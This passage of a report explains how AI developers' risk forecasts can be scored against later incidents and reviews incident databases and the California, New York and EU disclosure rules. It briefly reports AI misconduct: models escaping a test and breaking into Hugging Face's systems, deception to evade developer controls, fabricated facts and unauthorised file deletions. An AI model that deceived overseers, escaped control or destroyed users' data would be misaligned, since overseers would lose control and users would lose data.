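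Take a developer that makes 100 forecasts over several years. It gives 80 events a probability of 5%, and 8 of them happen. It gives the other 20 a probability of 40%, and 12 of them happen. The observed frequencies are therefore 10% and 60%, and the overall frequency is 20%. Murphy's three terms are:

- Calibration error: 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.05)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.01
- Resolution: 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.20)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.20)² = 0.04
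- Uncertainty: 0.20 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.16

The mean Brier score is the calibration error minus the resolution plus the uncertainty, or 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.13.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to read these numbers. If the developer had said 10% and 60% instead of 5% and 40%, it would have scored 0.12, which is 0.01 lower than its actual score. That difference is the calibration error. If it had said 20% every time, it would have scored 0.16, and the 0.04 difference between that and 0.12 is the resolution. The same subtractions work for the log score or any other score.

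The developer in this example understated its risks in both groups but could tell the groups apart. Readers can correct for the understatement once they have seen enough of its record. Brier found the opposite error in a set of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and he concluded that they should adjust their scale.

Poor resolution is harder to repair than poor calibration. A developer that gives every event a 20% probability is perfectly calibrated if a fifth of them happen, but nobody can tell from its forecasts which risks to prepare for. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to carry any information. A company that advertises its calibration should therefore publish its resolution too.

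The decomposition also needs many forecasts at each stated probability. In the table of four forecasts above, each probability occurs only once, so every observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. Murphy's formulas then give a perfect resolution of 0.25 and count the entire score of 0.20 as calibration error. This result is meaningless. Siegert suggests fitting a smooth curve through the forecasts and outcomes in such cases, but four points are too few for this to help much.

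### Skill relative to a baseline

A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. If a harm happens once in 1,000 releases, a developer that always gives it a probability of zero will have an average score of 0.001. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the meteorologists' working group JWGFVR, warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill.

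The usual remedy is to compare the forecast with a baseline, a simple rival that anyone could have produced. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean score / baseline's mean score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, one who matches the baseline has a score of 0, and one who does worse has a negative score. The developer with 100 forecasts has a skill score of 1 − 0.13/0.16, or about 0.19, relative to a baseline that always forecasts 20%.

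That baseline is a little unfair to the developer, because nobody knew beforehand that 20% of the events would happen. Brier met the same problem in his example of ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained three times, so the best constant forecast was 30%, which would have scored 0.42. A forecaster relying on past weather might have said 20% and scored 0.44.

More often the baseline is too weak. Siegert tested forecasts of Europe's average summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, made up to three months ahead. The forecasts reduced the error by about 36% compared with the long-run range of temperatures. Because Europe was warming, he also tried a baseline that started from the previous summer's temperature, and the improvement fell to 23%. AI models also change quickly, so an average over several years of releases would be easy to beat. Williams and colleagues used the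 rate observed for the previous model, which is harder to beat.

The skill score generally isn't proper, even when it is built from a score that is. Suppose a developer believes that a leak has a 5% chance and knows that the grader will compare this one forecast with a baseline of 10%. If there is no leak, the baseline scores 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies the developer's score by 100. If there is a leak, the baseline scores 0.81, and the division changes little. The developer would therefore get its best expected skill score by stating about 0.06% rather than 5%. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this incentive weakens as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a developer may make only a few per release. A grader can avoid the problem by subtracting the scores instead of dividing them, since the developer cannot influence the baseline's score.

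Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations. A company that forecasts leaked passwords and one that forecasts biological attacks can't be ranked by their mean scores. To be ranked, both would have to answer the same list of questions.

### Ranges, rates and counts

Many risk forecasts are about how often something will happen, and these need different scoring formulas. The hypothetical developer was 90% confident that its assistant would delete between 2 and 8 files per 100,000 sessions. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score for forecasts like this. The penalty is the width of the range, plus an extra amount if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% range, the extra amount is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. If the auditor finds 4.5 deletions per 100,000 sessions, the developer's penalty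 is 6, the width of its range. If the auditor finds 19, the penalty is 6 + 20 × 11 = 226. A developer that predicted a range of 0 to 100 would have a penalty of 100 in both cases. This score is also proper, and it discourages ranges that are too wide or too narrow.

If the forecast is a single rate, the grader can treat each use of the model as a separate yes-or-no event and add up the log scores. With N conversation turns, K incidents and a forecast rate p, the total is

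−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)].

Williams and colleagues chose the binomial negative log-likelihood for their preregistered tests. This score is a penalty that grows as the observed count becomes less probable under the forecast. Suppose a developer predicts 10 violations per 100,000 turns, which implies 50 in a check of 500,000 turns, but the check finds 80. The penalty is 786.8. A forecaster who had known the observed rate of 16 per 100,000 would still have scored 779.2, so the difference of 7.6 is more useful than the penalty alone. It means that the count was about 2,000 times (roughly e^7.6) more probable at the observed rate than at the forecast rate.

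For rare events, the Poisson approximation simplifies the calculation, since it needs only the expected count λ and the observed count K. The penalty is λ − K ln λ, leaving out a term that is the same for every forecast. This gives 50 − 80 ln 50 for the forecast and 80 − 80 ln 80 for the observed rate, which again differ by 7.6.

The same approximation shows whether chance could explain the miss. A forecast of 50 incidents should typically be off by about 7, the square root of 50, and the probability of 80 or more is below 1 in 10,000. This assumes the incidents are independent. If a single user caused 30 of them by repeating one prompt, the evidence against the forecast would be much weaker.

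A likelihood is hard to picture, so Williams and colleagues mostly describe their results with the symmetric multiplicative error, max(a/b, b/a), where a is the forecast rate and b is the observed rate. In the example, the error is 16/10, or 1.6, and it would be the same if the developer had forecast 16 and observed 10. They argue that the important practical question is whether a forecast is wrong by a large factor. Most readers will also find "off by a factor of 1.6" easier to understand than a penalty of 7.6.

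But the factor doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. With 8 violations in 50,000 turns it would still be 1.6, although the forecast implied 5 violations and, if it were correct, 8 or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The factor is also undefined when either count is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half an incident to the count and one turn to the total, so zero incidents in 100,000 simulated turns becomes a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000. With only 10,000 simulated turns, the forecast would be about 5 per 100,000, so when a developer has seen no failures, its forecast depends mainly on the size of its test.

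The factor can also reward understatement. A developer might see a 90% chance of 1 incident per 100,000 turns and a 10% chance of 100 incidents, perhaps because it isn't sure that a safeguard works. Its expected rate is 10.9, and forecasting that rate gives it the best expected likelihood score. But its expected multiplicative error is lowest if it forecasts 3.3. The factor is therefore a good way to describe a result, but the likelihood is a better basis for a grade.

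### Common minor failures and rare serious ones

Adding up likelihoods over several kinds of harm creates a different problem. Suppose the true rate of a harm is b and the developer's forecast is c times as high. The extra penalty per turn, compared with a perfect forecast, is approximately

b(c − 1 − ln c).

The part in brackets depends only on the factor by which the forecast is wrong. Because it is multiplied by the true rate, the penalty for forecasting half the true rate is a hundred times larger for a harm that occurs 300 times per 100,000 turns than for one that occurs 3 times.

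In the GPT-5.4 forecasts of Williams and colleagues, a common failure affected the score far more than a rare one. They subtracted the penalty for using the previous model's rate from the penalty for their simulation, so a positive difference means the simulation did worse. For fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, the simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 turns, the previous rate was 268, and the actual rate was 322. The difference in penalty per turn was +0.000996. For extremism, which includes propaganda and help with recruitment, the simulation predicted 1.3, the previous rate was 0.9, and the actual rate was 4.6. The simulation was closer, but the difference was only −0.0000136, about 1/73 as large. Ignoring signs, the differences for all eleven categories of disallowed content and sensitive conversations, including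 violence, self-harm and sexual content involving minors, add up to less than a quarter of the difference for fabricated facts.

An unweighted total thus mostly measures how well a developer forecasts its most common failures. A grader that considers some harms worse than others can multiply each category's score by a severity weight. With a weight of 100 for extremism and 1 for fabricated facts, the extremism difference becomes −0.00136, and the simulation scores better on the two categories combined. It does so at any extremism weight above about 73.

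Multiplying a penalty by a fixed positive weight doesn't change which forecast is best, so it gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores, meaning scores that reward honest forecasts, is also proper. Weights that depend on the outcome, such as a heavier penalty for unexpected harm than for a false alarm, can lead forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe.

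Statistics can't determine how large the weights should be, because that is a moral judgement. Whether one extremist reply is as bad as 20 invented facts or 2,000 depends on what each leads to, and people will disagree. Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. If a category has a weight of 100 and only three incidents, a fourth may change the overall result. The grader should therefore set the weights before release, ideally without the developer's involvement, and publish the score for each category so that readers can apply their own weights.

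### Claims without a probability

None of these formulas works for a statement such as "this model is below the Critical threshold", because it contains no number. A grader can only sort such statements into a table with four outcomes: hits (the developer warned of a harm and it happened), false alarms (a warning but no harm), misses (a harm but no warning) and correct negatives (neither).

The classic example comes from 1884, when Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published his forecasts of whether conditions in 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combined the results:

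| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. A critic named Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. An AI developer that called every release safe would have similarly high accuracy if serious incidents were rare.

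Gilbert left out the correct negatives. Of the 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, 28 were hits, or 23%. Gilbert then subtracted the hits expected from random guessing, which gave 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, 55%, and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he had raised a false alarm, 2.6%, which gave 0.523. Both measures are still in use. Gilbert's score is much lower because the 72 false alarms are a large share of his 123 cases but a tiny share of the quiet periods in Peirce's formula. The share of harms forecast should never be the only grade, since a developer could reach 100% by warning about everything.

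No scoring measure can recover probabilities that the forecaster left out. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "favourable" forecasts and 0.9% of his "unfavourable" ones. If he had stated those percentages, his Brier score would have been about 14% better than that of a constant forecast at the overall rate of 1.8%. When his forecasts are treated as certainties, as in the table, his score is 90% worse than the constant forecast's. He had useful information about tornadoes that his yes-or-no forecasts left out. A developer that rates a model below Critical may also have useful information that the rating leaves out.

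Sorting claims into the table also requires knowing what happened. Finley admitted that his reports, from more than 800 stations, did not adequately cover the 18 districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

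## How complete are the records of AI incidents?

Finley had stations to report tornadoes, though their reports were incomplete. Nobody runs a comparable network for AI incidents, so a grader has to piece the outcomes together from developers' voluntary disclosures, companies' reports to authorities, and public databases that rely mostly on the news.

### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection that depends on volunteers. An event enters the database when someone submits a report, usually a news article, and a human editor accepts the event as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions as of spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. In September, the newest incident on the database's front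 page was number 1,697 (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*).

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) classifies news events automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events and passes on roughly 1,000 events about AI a day. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and the label has been applied to a speech by a bank's chief executive about the dangers of AI. The OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. In the spring, more than a third of the entries were hazards.

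The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports by risk, cause and severity, and collects no events of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. A grader who finds an event in both the tracker and the AIID therefore has only one source for it.

Developers have conversation logs, bug reports and complaints that nobody else can see. Their own staff and software determine what counts as an incident, and outsiders learn only about the cases the company publishes, such as the six in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, suggests that the firms that understand AI failures best have a motive not to document them, because a written record of harms may help people who sue the company.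 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that developers' incident figures also reflect how much they invest in detection, so a company that searches harder may look more dangerous.

The European Union and California require developers to report certain serious incidents to authorities. The developer first has to decide that an event meets the legal definition, and the authority can then investigate. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither system requires the reports to be published, so the public doesn't know how many exist. Lawsuits sometimes reveal a number. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that the state's November suit concerns 80 loss-of-control incidents.

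### Can language models classify incidents?

Human editors can't read everything, so the reliability of automatic classification matters. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten AIID incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. Eight language models classified the same incidents using the same instructions. The ratings covered the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the cause, and the broad and narrow categories of risk.

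For ratings with a natural order, the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level.

With the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, cause and broad category. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The researchers then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level of agreement on every classification.

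These results are encouraging for sorting thousands of reports by topic, but they don't justify using a model to decide whether a forecast came true. The researchers tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the test, and one incident changes the share of exact matches by ten percentage points for most classifications. They also compared each model with the consensus but the two reviewers with each other, which favors the models. A consensus usually contains fewer errors than one person's rating, so a model no better than a reviewer could still get a higher score.

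Severity ratings are a particular worry because a forecast such as "no critical-severity incident within six months" depends entirely on them, and two experts with the same instructions agreed on them only weakly. Matching the experts' level of agreement is therefore a low standard for a model. Ratings can also change between runs of the same model. Opus 4.6 repeated its own ratings 94% of the time on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model, did so only 69% of the time. A grader who used Haiku might pass a forecast in one run and fail it in the next.

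The OECD's published method also creates a possible conflict of interest, because it uses OpenAI's models to label incidents, some of which involve OpenAI's products. Nothing suggests that this biases the labels in OpenAI's favour, but a grader could easily check by also labelling the incidents with another company's model.

### What the public record leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record of it, and the record must reach someone who reports it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter passed 70% of the incidents that reached it, only 12% would pass all six.

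Some kinds of incident are more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's shocking reply in English can go viral within hours, whereas a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never make the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that press-based records tend to miss technical failures in which nobody dies. A well-known developer could therefore get a worse grade than an obscure one with the same failure rate.

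Editors' choices about where to look also affect the record. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake election videos prompted him to work backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

Many incidents also reach the record late. In September 2026 the AIID added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to track his estranged wife, though a local station had reported it in October 2022. The same month it added an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich, after the indictment revealed that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the AIID's counts for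 past years keep changing for this reason. A grade issued two months after a forecast period ends will miss such cases. The resolution rule could make that grade provisional, set a date for a final one, perhaps two years later, and require a saved copy of the database for each.

Duplicates inflate AIM's incident count. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Duplicates arise partly because AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about a lawsuit or an inquest is likely to become a new incident. Other entries make the count too low. One covers a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 victims, and another combines a security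 breach by OpenAI's agents with a separate copyright lawsuit.

A risk statement usually concerns one model, but press reports often name only the product. Of the 11 incidents that Atherton groups under chatbots and self-harm, violence or related risks, at least seven have titles that mention ChatGPT but not the specific model. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes the same difficulty with car crashes, where reports often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one failure from another. The developer could usually look up the version in its logs, but the grader would then depend on the company whose forecast is being graded.

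### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose the file-editing assistant causes unrecoverable deletions at a rate r per session, a database records a share d of them, and customers run E sessions. The expected number of entries is

expected count = r × d × E.

If the developer's forecast of 4 deletions per 100,000 sessions is exactly right, a million sessions will produce 40 deletions. If the database records 10% of them, it will contain about four. A reader who took those four for the full total would wrongly conclude that the developer had overstated the risk tenfold.

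Very different assistants can produce the same four entries:

| Assistant | Deletions per 100,000 sessions | Share recorded | Sessions | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 4 | 10% | 1 million | 4 |
| Safe and closely watched | 0.4 | 100% | 1 million | 4 |
| Dangerous and poorly watched | 40 | 1% | 1 million | 4 |
| Safe and very popular | 0.4 | 10% | 10 million | 4 |

Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the grader knew that each deletion had a 10% chance of getting into the database, the 40 deletions would produce between 1 and 8 entries about 97% of the time. Dividing those counts by 10% would give estimates from 10 to 80 deletions.

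Incident entries rarely include counts of failures or users. For example, the OECD's AIM entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* mentions reports from "multiple developers" but doesn't give the number of deletions or the number of users.

A raw count of incidents can rise while the rate of harm falls, so interpreting it requires an estimate of how much people use the systems. In the AIID, Mengesha and colleagues found 2 entries about chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They also estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support related to self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. By these estimates, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33% while the number of entries rose sixfold. The estimates are rough because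 the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. They estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

If d stays constant, it cancels out when a grader compares two models, but press attention changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing effects: public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. A new flagship model may also attract far more reporters than its predecessor did.

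Public records are more useful for refuting a forecast than for confirming one. If the developer had predicted at most two deletions in a million sessions and the grader verified four from those sessions in the database, the forecast would be wrong however many others went unrecorded. An empty database would be little evidence that the forecast was right unless the grader also knew what share of incidents the database misses.

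### Estimating the missing incidents

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how many cases of a disease their records have missed. One method, capture-recapture, compares two incomplete lists. Suppose there are N incidents, the first database records n₁ of them, the second records n₂, and m appear in both. If the databases find incidents independently, the second should contain about the same share of the first one's incidents as it does of all incidents. In symbols, m/n₁ ≈ n₂/N, which gives

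N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

The first database's recording share d is then about m/n₂.

If 400 incidents occur and two databases each record 10% of them, each database has 40 entries, and on average 4 incidents appear in both. With that overlap, the formula correctly gives 40 × 40 / 4 = 400 incidents and a d of 10%. The method needs a fairly large number of incidents. With only 40 incidents, each database would have about four entries, the two would usually share none, and the formula would divide by zero.

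The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two databases find incidents independently. Suppose both find them only through the press, which covers 50 of the 400 incidents, and each database records 80% of those 50. Each still has 40 entries, but now 32 appear in both. The formula gives 50 incidents and a d of 80%, but the true values are 400 and 10%. The estimate of 50 matches the number of incidents the press covered. The other 350 had no chance of entering either database, so comparing the two can't reveal them.

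The AIID and AIM are probably closer to this second case, since Mengesha and colleagues expect their sources to overlap substantially. Adding a third database wouldn't help much if it also relied on the press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines both with a third database, AIAAIC, but all three consist of incidents from the news media. The databases also define an incident differently, which makes matching harder. If a grader doesn't notice that two entries describe the same event, m will be too small and the estimate of N too large. In the example, missing half of the 32 matches would raise the estimate from 50 to 100, which is closer to the truth only because one error partly offsets another.

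A better second list would come from people who don't learn about incidents from the news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes how information about pesticide injuries in the United States comes from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and medical laboratories, among others. For AI, the equivalents might be customer complaints, insurance claims and repair firms' records. Even these are not fully independent of the news, because a story may prompt more customers to complain.

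A random audit of the developer's logs avoids this problem. If an auditor finds 40 deletions in a random sample of sessions and 4 of them are in the AIID, d is about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 24%. That estimate applies only to deletions of this kind, because the same database may well record most deaths.

### Judging disputed cases

Even a complete list of incidents would include cases on which reasonable people disagree. A customer may say that the assistant deleted a file without permission, while the developer says that the customer clicked "yes". The resolution rule should include a way to settle such disputes, chosen before anyone knows which answer would suit the developer.

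The raters should work blind, from case files that omit the developer's name, the model's name and the number in the forecast. Otherwise a rater who knows that one more deletion will prove the forecast wrong may hesitate over a borderline case. Blinding will fail for famous incidents, which raters will recognise. Somebody who doesn't rate the cases can check that the right model was running.

At least three people should rate each case independently. Asking raters narrow questions works better than asking whether the case was an incident. For example, they could be asked whether a file disappeared, whether the assistant deleted it, whether the user had agreed, and whether the user could recover it within 24 hours. Raters also need a way to express doubt. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme for the AIID that lets analysts separate known causes of a failure from likely or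 possible ones.

Simple percentages can exaggerate how well raters agree. Suppose two raters judge 100 complaints and each accepts 10 as genuine, but only 5 of these are the same complaints. They agree on 90 of the 100 cases, because both also reject 85. Two people who each accepted a tenth of the cases at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, the simpler relative of the measure in the MIT test, corrects for this:

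κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A value this low suggests that the question is unclear. It is best to discover this before release, by having the raters practise on old incidents and rewriting any question they disagree on. After release, the grader should publish the number of cases that every rater accepted and the number that at least one accepted, here 5 and 15. If the forecast passes on both counts or fails on both, the disagreement doesn't affect the grade. If the results differ, the majority can decide, but the grader should tell readers that it was close.

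A language model could help sort the cases or act as an extra rater. The grader should first test the model on incidents that people have already judged, leaving out any used to tune its instructions. The MIT researchers plan to hold back such a test set for their tracker.

Both the developer and the person who reported the harm should be able to appeal. If only the developer could, successful appeals would always lower the count. An appeal should require new evidence by a fixed date and go to raters who haven't seen the case. The developer will often hold the most important evidence, since its logs show what the assistant did and whether the user agreed. So the resolution rule should count a credible complaint as an incident if the developer can't or won't produce the logs.

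## What must developers state before release and report afterwards?

The auditor of the file-editing assistant could read the developer's logs because the developer agreed. A law can compel such access, and disclosure laws could in principle supply the documents needed for grading, a risk statement published at release and a report of each later incident. California and the European Union already require both, and New York will from January 2027. To grade a statement against a report, an official would have to identify the model involved, find what the developer had said about it, and decide whether the incident contradicts that statement.

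### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence for it and gives public bodies the power to check.

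Every covered developer must publish a report no later than when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all this in a system card. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

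A grader can use this definition as the event to check for and the release date as the starting point. But the law doesn't require developers to state a probability, a time window or an amount of use, or to name a judge, so a developer can comply by summarising its tests and concluding that the risk is low.

After release, the developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

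- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

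If an incident hurts nobody and causes less than catastrophic damage, only the deception category can apply. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

Even when a report reaches the state, an official may have trouble matching it to a system card. The law lists four items for the reporting form: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use. The list omits the model's name and version and the amount of use, so an official would have to ask the developer for them.

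Outsiders will have much less information. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive redacted copies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report, which State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due that day. It will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so if it gives a total of five incidents, readers won't know whether five developers had one each or one developer had all five.

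The nearest thing to an official grade is the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption makes sense, because otherwise a developer that honestly put a risk at 1% would break the law whenever the unlikely event happened. But it means that an incident can't prove a violation by itself. The attorney general must also show that the statement was dishonest or unreasonable when the developer made it. Safety employees could supply that evidence, since the law forbids developers to punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause doesn't mention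 them.

Pressure to extend the law grew during 2026. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November, including wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. These recommendations are not law, but the governor had recently signed two related bills. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Such bodies could be well suited to checking old forecasts against later incidents, but the governor's office doesn't mention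 this.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendment aligns the Act with California's law. The amended text, the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and it requires nearly the same report before release.

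The main differences concern what happens after an incident. A developer must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder to delay a report by postponing a formal finding. The maximum penalty for a false statement is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the same exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

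The reporting form has the same four items as California's, but New York can add to them more easily. The Act lets the new office make rules and specifically allows it to consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happens after an incident. The office could therefore require the exact model version, the number of sessions and a reference to the original risk statement without new legislation. The incident reports will still be confidential. The office's first annual report, due in 2028, must contain anonymised totals and may include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

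In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang object that a threshold based on computing power can't account for AI agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. They also point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe incidents. This is also a serious obstacle to grading, because a developer who can't observe incidents has no logs for counting failures or uses.

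Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three state laws could be short-lived, because a bipartisan draft in Congress, not yet formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

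### The European Union

In the EU, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets developers' duties, and a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

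A signatory must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts such a model on the EU market. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that does this properly states in advance what would prove it wrong, which neither American law requires. The risk estimate can still be a word such as "moderate".

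The Act also requires the developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code sets deadlines for the initial report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The report must identify the model and the chain of events, and include related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

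The AI Office receives both model reports and incident reports, so an official there could match an incident to the developer's statement about that model. The official could also check whether the incident was one of the conditions that the developer had said would undermine its case. To calculate an incident rate, the official would have to ask for usage figures, because the code doesn't list them among the contents of an incident report. The public couldn't make these checks, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

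The penalties are much larger than the American ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to developers that intentionally or negligently breach the Act or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

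### Does the European duty cover incidents during testing?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an internal test. Lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act obliges developers to report such incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

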